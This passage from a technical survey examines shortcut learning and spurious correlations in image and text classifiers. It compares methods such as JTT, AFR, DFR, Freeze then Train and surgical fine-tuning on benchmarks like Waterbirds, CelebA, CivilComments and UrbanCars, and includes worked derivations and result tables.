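With $B = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the left side is 80, and the guess identifies every minority example. With $B = 1$, the left side can't exceed 1, so the guess identifies none, no matter how strong the correlation is. A cue that small does less harm, but it can still influence the classifier. On real benchmarks, where the condition is hard to check, Li and colleagues report an average gain of 20% in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training.

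Images can also have high losses for reasons unrelated to the cue. In Fazla and Hashemi's experiments, selecting the images with the highest early error worked well on Waterbirds but gave 35.2% on MetaShift and 28.5% on UrbanCars-B, about half of what random selection achieved. The hardest images in those two datasets evidently make a poor training set.

Wrong labels are a harder problem, because a mislabelled majority example looks just like a minority one. If someone has recorded a landbird in a forest as a waterbird, the network will give that label a low probability, and both JTT and AFR will give the image a large weight. If 1% of the landbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set had the wrong label, about 35 images would join the 56 genuine waterbirds on land, and more than a third of that group would be mislabelled. Labelling the backgrounds correctly wouldn't help, because a group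 consists of a label and a background, and the error is in the label. A wrong label doesn't make an example more likely to be selected by disagreement, but the refit will still learn from that label if the example is selected.

### Group labels in the tuning

JTT, AFR and SELF fit their weights without group labels, but their designers chose the settings using worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. For JTT, those settings include the stopping time $T$ and the weight $\lambda_{\text{up}}$. Liu and colleagues found that group labels on the validation data were essential for tuning JTT and similar methods.

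Without group labels for validation, JTT can do worse than ordinary training. Setting $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ to 1 makes the two identical, so with enough group-labelled validation data JTT should never do worse. But when Zheng and colleagues chose the settings by worst-class accuracy on CelebA, JTT scored 40.6% and ordinary training 45.6%. Worst-class accuracy is a poor substitute for worst-group accuracy on CelebA because about 94% of the blond people are women. A classifier could misclassify every blond man and still be correct on about 94% of the blond class.

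Someone with a group-labelled validation set could run DFR on it instead, so the advantage of the guessing methods is that they may need fewer group labels. Choosing between a few settings takes less data than fitting a last layer. Qiu and colleagues report that AFR clearly beats a leading method that trains on group labels when only a few such labels are available, and LaBonte and colleagues found a similar result for SELF. ShortcutProbe and the selection method of Fazla and Hashemi use no group labels even for tuning.

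### How far the benchmarks can rank the methods

Even with the tuning rules fixed, small differences between methods mean little. Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds is known to contain wrong labels, and they used the standard uncorrected version. Wrong labels in the test set lower even a perfect classifier's score, and several methods already score around 90%, within a few points of one another. Papers measure their gains against the accuracy of ordinary training, which varies between papers by far more than those few points.

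CivilComments exists in two versions. Liu et al. and Qiu et al. scored each demographic identity separately, which gives 16 groups, while Hill et al. merged all the identities into one cue, which gives four. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, because the lowest accuracy among 16 groups tends to be lower than the lowest among four.

Results can also differ between papers when the method and dataset have the same names. LaBonte and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy of about 65% after refitting the last layer on half of MultiNLI's validation set with the classes balanced, while Zheng and colleagues found 72.6%. That gap is larger than most differences between methods in Zheng and colleagues' table. Many papers also copy competing methods' scores instead of rerunning the methods. Fazla and Hashemi did so for most of the competing methods on Waterbirds and the coloured digits,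 but ran the comparisons on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B themselves.

The ranking of methods can reverse from one task to another. Ravuru and Srivastava tested a method that weights the examples to balance the groups and trains the classifier alongside a small model that is given only the shortcut patterns. On the word-overlap sentence pairs of McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, this joint training raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points, more than any other method, while refitting the last layer brought no worthwhile gain. On CivilComments, refitting the last layer came first with 71.8%, and joint training reached 64.7%.

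The effect of the patterns also depends on the method. With a simpler version of the same two-model approach, the list of insults gave a worst-group accuracy of 69.3% on CivilComments, and the UNMASK patterns gave 66.0%. The UNMASK version was more accurate on harmless comments that mention any of the eight identities and less accurate on toxic ones. Which classifier is better depends on whether wrongly flagging a harmless comment is worse than missing an abusive one, but worst-group accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad.

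## When refitting the last layer is not enough

A new last layer can only recombine the encoder's outputs, so refitting fails if the encoder has not learned the core feature well or has mixed it with the cue in a way that no weighted sum can undo. Refitting can also fail if the refitting data contain a second shortcut, or if no example in them breaks the correlation between the cue and the label.

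### Core features that training neglects

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, derived a condition under which ordinary training produces features good enough for refitting. Their model resembles that of Zheng and colleagues. The label is $y = m + \varepsilon_c$, where $m$ is the core signal and $\varepsilon_c$ is core noise, such as annotators' mistakes, with variance $\eta_c^2$. During training, the cue is $s = y + \varepsilon_s$, where the noise $\varepsilon_s$ has variance $\eta_s^2$. On new data, the cue is only $\varepsilon_s$.

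Both signals help to predict $y$ during training, and the squared loss is smallest for the mixture

$$z = \alpha m + (1-\alpha)s, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2 + \eta_s^2}.$$

Suppose the encoder passes on only this mixture. A new last layer can rescale $z$ but can't separate its parts. To bring $m$ back to full size, it has to divide by $\alpha$, which multiplies the cue's noise by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha = \eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$. The average squared error on new data is then

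$$\eta_c^2 + \left(\frac{\eta_c^2}{\eta_s^2}\right)^2 \eta_s^2 = \eta_c^2\left(1 + \frac{\eta_c^2}{\eta_s^2}\right).$$

The core noise $\eta_c^2$ is unavoidable. The error is 10% above the minimum when the core noise is a tenth of the cue's noise, and eleven times the minimum when it is ten times the cue's noise. (A smaller rescaling does somewhat better when $m$ varies little.) For a two-layer linear network with unlimited data, Ye and colleagues proved that the error after refitting converges to at most this value when the core noise is smaller than the cue's. When the core noise is larger, they proved a lower bound that also grows with $\eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$.

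They tested the theory on Waterbirds by flipping labels in the training and refitting data while keeping the background matched to the label in 95% of examples. They compared refitting on the trained encoder with refitting on the ImageNet encoder it had started from. With correct labels, training on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points. It lowered accuracy with 6% of labels flipped, and by 5.5 points with 10% flipped. On CelebA, the gain shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 but stayed positive even though the core noise (10%) exceeded the cue's (6%), so the condition is evidently not an exact threshold.

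To keep the correlation constant, Ye and colleagues flipped the labels of as many minority images as majority images in each class. At 10% label noise, this gives practically all 240 minority images in Waterbirds a wrong label that matches the background, so the only images that still break the correlation are mislabelled majority images. Some of the harm may therefore come from losing the correctly labelled exceptions, and not only from the added noise.

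Their remedy, Freeze then Train, protects some features from the labels:

1. Run the training images through a pretrained encoder, and use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the representation varies most. These directions supply a fixed share of the new representation, a quarter in the main experiments.
2. Train a second copy of the encoder in the ordinary way to supply the rest.
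3. Refit the last layer on the combined representation.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after refitting the last layer. The test labels are correct. The figures are not comparable with those in earlier sections, because Ye and colleagues used only two groups, one for each background.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary training | JTT | Freeze then Train | Pretrained features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
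| None | 95.0% | 93.3% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 86.8% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 78.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

JTT's performance fell the most, as expected, since it upweights misclassified examples. Freeze then Train lost little, but at 10% noise, pretrained features that had never been trained on Waterbirds did slightly better. The method seems to work here mainly by preserving the bird features the encoder learned from ImageNet. Freezing half of the representation instead of a quarter gave 93.6% on average over six noise levels, against 92.9% for pretrained features alone, so the trained half added a little. Freezing can't help much when the encoder hasn't learned the core feature in pretraining, as with BERT on MultiNLI.

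Even when core noise is low, a network may not learn the core feature if it is hard to compute. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained small networks on inputs of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits carried an easy feature that a linear classifier can compute, and the other half carried a hard one based on XOR. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of the examples, but the networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched in only 80%. If we treat the hard feature as the core one and the easy feature as the cue, the core noise was lower than the cue's. Ye and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this case because it applies only to linear features. A probe could reliably recover the hard feature only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did hardly better, so replacing the last layer, even with a small network, would not have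 helped.

Hermann and Lampinen also trained image networks from random weights on pictures in which two features both predicted the label perfectly. The networks represented colour better than shape, and shape better than texture. Probes on untrained networks gave the same order. In some layers of one network, AlexNet, the neglected feature was harder to recover after training than before, an effect they call suppression. The suppression was often only partial, and all their data were synthetic. Still, suppression fits the weak probe results for cars and trucks in the Dominoes images when the two halves always matched.

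Some core features are too hard for a given network to learn. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, fine-tuned BERT on tasks with a single added cue. One task was to decide whether the first five numbers in either of two lists add up to a multiple of 7, 11 or 13. Another was to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Training the whole network with less weight on examples where the cue predicts the correct label removed nearly all reliance on the cue. But accuracy on examples without the cue stayed between 50% and 52%, about the same as guessing, so BERT had not learned to use the core features instead. Much larger models may manage these tasks.

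### Tuning other layers

If the problem is in the encoder, one can retrain part of it. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tuned one block of layers at a time, with the rest frozen, on a small amount of labelled data from the new conditions. The best block to tune depended on how the conditions had changed.

A one-number example shows why refitting the last layer can fail. Suppose the encoder computes $\max(x, 0)$, every training input is positive, and the label equals $x$. A last-layer weight of 1 then predicts every label exactly. If a new camera reverses the sign of every input, the encoder always outputs zero, and no last-layer weight can recover the label. Changing the first layer's weight from 1 to $-1$ restores the correct predictions. Lee and colleagues proved that the first layer of a two-layer network can undo any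 invertible linear change to the inputs, but the last layer sometimes can't. If the labels are rescaled instead, the last layer can always correct for the change, even though the first layer sometimes can't.

Researchers found the same pattern when they deliberately damaged a trained image network with random noise. When the noise was in the first block, tuning that block brought accuracy to 92.5%, while tuning the last layer brought it to only 33.7%. On medical images from a new hospital, tuning only the earliest layer gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for tuning the whole network and 90.1% for tuning the last layer. On satellite images from other regions and years, tuning the last three blocks gave 44.9%, compared with 36.9% for tuning the last layer.

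On Waterbirds and CelebA, however, tuning the last layer worked best, reaching 89.9% and 86.2%, compared with 88.0% and 82.2% for tuning the whole network. These results support Kirichenko and colleagues for the kind of change they studied, where only the correlation changes and the images stay the same. A new hospital may change both the images and the correlation. Someone who doesn't know which layers to tune can try each block and compare the results on held-out data. Lee and colleagues also tested an automatic rule that gives higher learning rates to layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights. It matched or beat tuning the whole network but fell short of tuning the best block on most datasets.

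### Core and spurious signals in the same units

Le and colleagues found signs that an encoder trained on skin lesion images had mixed the core feature with the cue. The cue was coloured patches, which appeared in 46% of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones. To create the missing group, they pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. They then applied DFR with 60 validation images per group.

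| Group | Accuracy before DFR | Accuracy after DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, real patch | 100% | 95.8% |

Accuracy rose by 21 points for malignant lesions without a patch but fell by 17 points for benign lesions without one, so the mean of these two groups rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Much of the improvement therefore came from a general shift towards the answer "malignant". This shift is unsurprising because 88% of the training images were benign, but only half of the refitting images were.

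After refitting, accuracy was higher with a patch than without one in both classes. A model that treated every patch as a sign of a benign lesion would do worse on malignant lesions with patches, so that rule can't explain the result. One possible explanation is that pasted patches look different from real ones. In the refitting data, every pasted patch was on a malignant lesion and every real patch was on a benign one, so the balanced set may have introduced a new shortcut. Le and colleagues did not test for this.

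They looked instead at individual units, the entries of the representation. DFR set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. Heat maps suggested that it discarded units that responded to patches, image edges or skin, and kept some that responded only to the lesion. But it also kept units that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one.

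The last layer can sometimes separate two signals that share a unit. If one unit computes $c + p$, where $c$ is the lesion signal and $p$ is 1 with a patch and 0 without, and a second unit computes $p$, the last layer can subtract the second from the first to recover $c$. A unit that switches from the lesion to the patch when a patch is present computes something closer to $(1-p)c + p$. Subtracting $p$ leaves $(1-p)c$, which is zero for every lesion with a patch. If all the units behaved like this, no last layer could diagnose those lesions. In this network, some units apparently responded to the lesion alone, so the lesion signal was not completely lost.

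Le and colleagues raise doubts about the accuracy of the heat maps. Even if the maps are accurate, they can't show how much a mixed unit affects the final answer. Testing that would require adding or removing patches and measuring the change in the score.

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), try to separate mixed units while leaving both the encoder and the last layer unchanged:

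1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the network's representations. This small network turns each representation into a longer list of numbers, most of them close to zero, and reconstructs the representation from the list.
2. Using a few labelled images, measure how strongly each number in the list correlates with the presence of the cue.
3. Set the 1% of numbers with the highest correlations to zero, reconstruct the representation, and pass it to the original last layer.

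They compared this muting with DFR, using 25 or 200 labelled images per group. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset and network | Original network | DFR, 25 / 200 labels | Muting, 25 / 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 20.6% / 73.0% | 74.9% / 74.8% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% / 66.1% | 52.8% / 58.9% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 78.4% / 83.4% | 83.3% / 83.6% |
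| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% / 57.0% | 41.2% / 50.3% |

Muting has the clearest advantage when labels are scarce. It estimates one correlation at a time, whereas DFR must fit all the last layer's weights together. With 25 skin images per group, DFR gave ResNet-50 a lower worst-group accuracy than no correction did, but it helped AlexNet. With AlexNet on Waterbirds, DFR was better than muting throughout. It is also unclear whether muting works by isolating the cue. On Waterbirds, accuracy stayed high until more than 70% of the numbers were muted. Ahsan and colleagues take this as evidence of a stable separation, but it could also mean that most of the numbers are redundant.

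### More than one shortcut

Balancing the groups for one cue leaves any other cue correlated with the label. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars to study this problem. It is a dataset for telling urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and an extra object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the label in 95% of the training images, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of them.

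The table shows how many points accuracy falls, relative to accuracy on data like the training data, when one or both cues are misleading.

| Method and labelled cues | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| DFR, background labelled | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| DFR, object labelled | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| DFR, both labelled | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
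| Group DRO, both labelled | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for one cue made the network more dependent on the other. Training the whole network on subsampled data produced a far stronger effect. Subsampling by background increased the accuracy drop from misleading objects to 36.4 points, and subsampling by object increased the drop from misleading backgrounds to 60.2 points.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a least-squares classifier uses only the two cues, object and background, each coded as $+1$ or $-1$. Because the cues largely duplicate each other, each gets a weight of about 0.50. Balancing the background reduces its weight to zero and raises the object's to 0.90, since only the object now helps predict the label.

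Even with both cues labelled, DFR was right on only about 45% of the images where both cues were misleading, while Group DRO was right on about 75%. The DFR runs were probably not the recommended version, so this gap may not be strong evidence that refitting is insufficient. UrbanCars has a validation set in which neither cue predicts the label, so refitting on it should not strengthen either cue. The researchers also list group labels on the training images among DFR's inputs, and they seem to have refitted on reused training data. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that this works less well, and the training data has very few images with two misleading cues.

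Methods that infer the groups have another difficulty, because a network learns different shortcuts at different times. After one pass through UrbanCars, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. So JTT corrected mainly for the background when its first network trained for one pass, and mainly for the object when it trained for two. Each time, reliance on the other cue increased.

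In language tasks, the shift to a second cue depends on how hard the real task is. Ravichander and colleagues gave BERT two cues and reweighted the examples against one of them. They measured reliance on the other cue as the share of answers that agreed with it, where 50% means no reliance. This share rose only from 53% to 59% when the task was to compare the first numbers of two lists, but it rose from 69% to 99.5% on the multiples task and from 73% to 100% on the pronoun task. Accuracy on examples without either cue hardly changed. Results were similar with a larger model, DeBERTa. The datasets were mostly synthetic and had no more than two cues.

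Li, Evtimov and colleagues propose fitting several last layers on one encoder. Each layer is trained on images edited in one way, such as with new backgrounds or textures. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a test image shows and weights the layers' predictions accordingly. On UrbanCars, where they also trained the encoder, the drops fell to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. On ImageNet, they kept the encoder frozen. One ImageNet shortcut is a watermark in Chinese characters, common in training pictures of cartons. Adding a similar watermark to the test images lowered accuracy by 25.4 points in an ordinary network and by 6.2 points with the new last layers. Reliance on texture and background also fell. The frozen encoder had therefore learned enough to reduce reliance on all three shortcuts, but the researchers had to know which cues to edit.

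### When no example breaks the correlation

Suppose every waterbird in the data is on water and every landbird is on land, so the two minority groups are empty. The usual weight $N/(4n_g)$ then requires dividing by zero for those groups, and subsampling every group to the size of the smallest leaves no images.

Other weights don't help. Let $f_A$ be a classifier that uses only the bird and $f_B$ one that uses only the background, with equal confidence. They give the same output on every image in the data, so for any weights $w_i$,

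$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell\big(f_A(x_i), y_i\big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell\big(f_B(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Group DRO can't distinguish the two classifiers either, because their losses are equal within every group. The rule that training produces then depends only on its inductive biases, such as those towards large or simple features, and these often lead to reliance on the background.

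A better algorithm could not solve this from the data alone. When bird and background are perfectly correlated, naming the bird and naming the background have the same images and labels, so an algorithm that learns to name the bird will do so even when someone wants it to name the background. Ye and colleagues likewise conclude that, without knowing the new conditions, nobody can tell which learned features will stay informative.

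The deciding information has to come from somewhere else. DFR gets it from held-out images that break the correlation, which can work if the encoder has learned the core feature anyway. If such images don't exist, people can make them, as Le and colleagues did with pasted patches, at the risk of introducing new artefacts. People can also identify the cue directly. Ahsan and colleagues' muting method requires only labels showing which images contain the cue. When they used only benign lesions for the correction, 25 with a patch and 25 without, worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50 was still 74.3%.

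Unlabelled images from the new conditions are another source. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a method with two stages:

1. Train several classifiers, called heads, that all fit the labelled data but give answers that are as unrelated as possible on the unlabelled images. The loss adds a term for the mutual information between the heads' answers, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's.
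2. Pick the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, ask a person to label them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

Suppose there are two heads and the unlabelled images contain all four combinations of bird and background equally often. If both heads use the background, their predictions are identical, and the mutual information between them is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If one head uses the bird and the other uses the background, the mutual information is zero, and both heads still fit the labelled data perfectly. We can then choose which head to keep from the label of a single landbird on water.

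In practice, nothing guarantees that one of the heads will use the bird, because two heads can also differ over lighting or some other irrelevant property. The method also needs unlabelled images in which the cue and the core feature predict different labels. If those images show only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the bird rule and the background rule give the same label for every image, so making the heads disagree has to produce some other rule.

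## Large pretrained models and language models

Most of the experiments so far used a ResNet-50 or BERT, both small by current standards, and trained the whole network on the biased data before refitting its last layer. People who use a large pretrained model often keep it frozen and fit only a linear probe on its representation. The biased data can then distort only the probe, and balanced data may correct that distortion. But any link between objects and backgrounds that the encoder learned in pretraining stays in the representation.

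### Large frozen image encoders

Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, tested how well a good encoder does without any balancing. They froze 18 pretrained networks and fitted an ordinary linear classifier on each one's representation of the Waterbirds training images. The networks were trained on ImageNet, on SWAG (a larger collection of photographs labelled by their hashtags), or on SWAG and then ImageNet. The table shows a selection. ViT stands for vision transformer, a newer design than ResNet, and ViT-H is larger than ViT-L.

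| Frozen network | Pretraining data | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 69.7% | 85.1% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 67.1% | 84.2% |
| ViT-L-16 | ImageNet | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| ViT-L-16 | SWAG | 78.9% | 90.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | SWAG, then ImageNet | 87.1% | 94.1% |
| ViT-H-14 | SWAG, then ImageNet | 90.1% | 95.2% |

Among the larger networks pretrained on ImageNet alone, size made little difference. Changing only the pretraining data of ViT-L-16 raised its worst-group accuracy by 20 points.

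Mehta and colleagues compare their best result with the 89.2% that Group DRO reached on a ResNet-50. That comparison mostly reflects the difference in encoders, since on a frozen ResNet-50 their method reached 69.7%, below the 72.6% they cite for ordinary training of the whole network. They also used group labels on the validation images to choose among nine combinations of settings.

It is unclear whether the probes on better encoders relied less on the background. A probe with clearer information about the bird makes fewer mistakes even if the background affects its score as much as before, and Mehta and colleagues did not swap backgrounds to check. Balanced data probably still helps with strong encoders, since Izmailov and colleagues reached 94.0% by training a last layer on balanced data on top of a frozen modern network, though they used a different network from Mehta and colleagues.

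*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reported that larger pretrained networks did better on the worst group in Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On CelebA, size made no significant difference, and networks trained from random weights didn't improve with size on any of the datasets. Larger size thus seems to help mainly when the network has learned something useful for the task in pretraining.

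Results also depend on how the probe is trained. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports that stochastic gradient descent can produce very different linear classifiers on the same frozen representation, some with higher worst-group accuracy. Mehta and colleagues stopped after 20 passes through the data, so training the probes to convergence might change their figures.

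Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on the newer encoders DINO and DeBERTa. With DINO on CelebA, standardisation worked about as well as whitening, and DeBERTa had a much higher worst-group accuracy than BERT. But they fine-tuned both encoders on the biased data first, and neither is especially large, so these results are only weak evidence about large frozen models.

### Image-language models

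CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2 each have an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. They can classify an image without further training, which is called zero-shot classification, by comparing its vector with the vectors of descriptions such as "a photo of a waterbird".

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) reports that zero-shot CLIP has an average accuracy of 74.5% on Waterbirds but a worst-group accuracy of 51.3%. For SigLIP 2, the figures are 72.4% and 50.9%. Neither model had trained on Waterbirds, so the correlation in its training set can't explain these gaps. The encoders may have learned from web captions that certain birds go with certain scenery. The class descriptions used for zero-shot classification may also lower accuracy, since people rarely write "landbird" in a caption.

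To find out how these encoders represent backgrounds, Zaazou and Thomas pasted objects onto scenes and compared the vector of the composite, $v_{ab}$, with the vectors of the object alone, $v_a$, and the scene alone, $v_b$:

$$S = \frac{v_{ab}\cdot(v_a+v_b)}{\|v_{ab}\|\,\|v_a+v_b\|}.$$

A score of 1 means that the composite's vector points in the same direction as the sum of its parts' vectors. Over 300,000 composites, SigLIP 2 averaged 0.91 and CLIP 0.82. Encoders trained on labelled images scored about 0.72 to 0.75, and DINOv2, trained without labels or captions, scored 0.66. All of them used ViT-B/16 or a similar architecture.

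If object and background vectors add, a linear layer can in principle subtract the background. But the score overstates the evidence for additivity, because all image vectors in these models point in roughly similar directions. If any two unrelated pictures had a cosine similarity of 0.6, a composite would score $1.2/\sqrt{3.2} \approx 0.67$ against the sum of the vectors for two unrelated pictures.

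Refitting experiments provide more direct evidence. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) compares several methods for classifying Waterbirds images with two CLIP encoders. One method estimates a background direction from pictures of scenery and removes it from the representation before fitting an ordinary last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

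| Classifier | CLIP ViT | CLIP ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| Ordinary last layer | 72.3% | 61.4% |
| Ordinary last layer, background removed using 20 nature pictures | 82.4% | 62.8% |
| DFR | 85.7% | 80.4% |

(The zero-shot figures are lower than those of Zaazou and Thomas, perhaps because the pretrained weights or the descriptions differed.)

Balancing the data used to train the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points with one encoder and 19 with the other, so the 2022 claim holds up reasonably well for CLIP. Removing a background direction, which was done without group labels, recovered most of that gain for the ViT but almost none for the ResNet, so the background is evidently easier to separate in some encoders than in others.

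Zaazou and Thomas change the encoder itself, with a method that needs no minority examples from the task:

1. Cut out an object, paste it onto many random backgrounds, and average the frozen encoder's vectors for the results. The backgrounds largely average out, leaving a target vector for that object.
2. Train the encoder to give the object this same vector on any background.
3. Freeze the encoder and fit an ordinary linear probe on the biased task data.

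The method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds exceeded 90% even when bird type matched background in every training image. With the usual 95% correlation, the method did slightly better than Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). It also beat a control trained on the same composites with class labels, so the extra images alone don't explain the gain.

The averaged targets were necessary. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with one random vector per class, the encoder still reached 90.2% on a synthetic bird task, but its worst-group accuracy on a task with real photographs was 11.7%. The encoder had learned to ignore backgrounds but had also lost much of what it had previously learned.

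The random backgrounds add examples of the same object in different surroundings, which the biased data lacks. Someone must still decide that the background is irrelevant and separate it from the object. The Waterbirds result also comes from a favourable test, because the composites used the same collections of birds and scenes as Waterbirds. Zaazou and Thomas report that the benefit carries over to real photographs of animals and vehicles.

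### When two text features always go together

If all the code in a training set is in Spanish and all the prose is in English, a classifier can separate the two by language or by type of text. No reweighting can favour either rule, because both fit every example. Testing the classifier on English code and Spanish prose shows which feature it uses.

In a 2026 experiment, researchers ran this test on 663 pairs drawn from 37 text features, including language, capital letters, emotional tone and whether a passage contained lies. They used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and compared three ways of training a classifier:

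- fine-tuning the whole model to answer a question about the passage,
- fitting a linear probe on the model's internal activations, averaged over the passage,
- fitting a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

A single strength score per feature correctly predicted the winning feature in 92% of held-out pairs with fine-tuning and 96% with the averaged probe.

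A simple model explains what makes a feature strong for the averaged probe. Suppose being code shifts the average activation by $a$ and being prose by $-a$, while Spanish shifts it by $b$ and English by $-b$. The training classes are then centred at $a+b$ and $-(a+b)$, so a heavily regularised probe points roughly along $a+b$. English code is at $a-b$, and its score is

$$(a+b)^\top(a-b) = \|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2.$$

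The probe classifies the input as code only if $a$ is longer than $b$. It therefore relies on whichever feature changes the activations more, much as the max-margin classifier relies on a large cue rather than a small core feature.

A probe's reliance on a shortcut is only a rough guide to what the fine-tuned model would use, since the probe's ranking of features had a correlation of 0.63 with the ranking from fine-tuning. A probe is a better guide when it reads the activations the model uses to produce its answer. In three other language models, the correlation with fine-tuning was 0.86 to 0.89 for the probe at the last token, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for the averaged probe.

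A written instruction naming the intended feature usually made the fine-tuned model rely more on that feature, but hardly affected the averaged probe. When the model is frozen, people may therefore have fewer ways to steer the classifier without changing the data.

The researchers also added examples that broke the correlation. The effect depended on the number of these examples, not their share of the training set. Adding a whole third group, such as English code labelled "code", was enough to get the missing fourth group, in this case Spanish prose, right in 69% of feature pairs. This approach can fail because the three groups also fit the rule "Spanish or code", which misclassifies Spanish prose. Most failures involved features much weaker than their partner, especially lying and similar behaviours, which is a concern for anyone training a classifier to detect lies.

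The passages were artificial, and AI agents did much of the experimental work. The lead researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, though the overall account was probably right.

### Can the angle between two probes reveal a shortcut?

A probe can show that a cue is present in a representation, but not that the model uses it. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes using the angle between two probes to tell the difference. One probe predicts the task label and the other predicts the cue, with weight vectors $w_c$ and $w_s$. The measure is

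$$|\cos(w_c, w_s)| = \frac{|w_c^\top w_s|}{\|w_c\|\,\|w_s\|}.$$

Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In one version, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training examples had this cue, Llama's accuracy on ordinary text fell from 93.2% to 49.0% and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%. The measure in the later layers was about 0.27 for Llama and 0.33 for Gemma. With a different cue, a speaker label before each review, the measure was lower and Gemma's accuracy fell only to 84.2%, even though the probe could identify the speaker label almost perfectly.

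The other results fit less well. Llama's accuracy was about 30 points lower without the speaker label, but its measure stayed between roughly 0.09 and 0.15. On a language inference task with word overlap as the cue, the measure was in about the same range, and accuracy dropped by only 15 points.

There is also reason to doubt, in principle, that a small cosine is reassuring, because the measure leaves out the last-layer weights that determine the decision. In the two-number example from the start, the bird and the background are separate, perpendicular entries of the representation, so the cosine is zero. Yet the last layer gives the background twice the bird's weight and gets every minority example wrong.

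Singh also trained the models with a penalty that discourages this alignment. Accuracy on text without the correlation rose by exactly 10.0 points in all four combinations of model and task where the method helped, for example from 69.6% to 79.6% and from 80.2% to 90.2%. Independent measurements would rarely agree so closely. The main results come from one random seed, and the plots meant to show variation between seeds are labeled "illustrative". The penalty needs independent replication before anyone relies on it. JTT failed because its first model made too few errors to upweight. With the capitals cue, the first Llama model misclassified only 7 of 10,000 training examples.

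### Generative text classifiers

The classifiers discussed so far are discriminative: they estimate the probability of a label given the input, $P(y \mid x)$. A generative classifier estimates how probable the input is under each label and picks the label that maximises $P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$. Some researchers have suggested that this makes it less prone to shortcuts, because it must model the whole input and not just the most convenient cue.

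Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found the opposite in their tests. They first compared a small generative network with a discriminative one of nearly equal size, using artificial data with a core feature, noise and a cue that matched the label 90% of the time. The discriminative network did better on average and in the worst group.

This result may depend on the particular generative model. Within each class, it fits a single bell curve to each input number, but the cue has two peaks, one for the 90% of examples that follow the correlation and one for the rest. If the peaks are at $+1$ and $-1$ and very narrow, the best single curve for the positive class has mean 0.8 and variance 0.36. A cue value of $+1$ then counts as evidence of about 85 to 1 for the positive class, when the true odds are 9 to 1. A more flexible model could avoid this mistake. If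 both kinds of classifier learned the training distribution perfectly, they would agree on every example, by Bayes' rule.

Kasa and colleagues then compared BERT with GPT-2, an early language model that predicts text one token at a time. In the generative version, the label comes before the text, and the model scores the whole text under each label. They also tested hybrids that are trained on text and label together but predict only the label when classifying. The table gives worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, with networks trained from random weights in the first three columns.

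| Classifier | 3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, generative | 0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, hybrid | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Masked language model, hybrid | 0% | 48.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |

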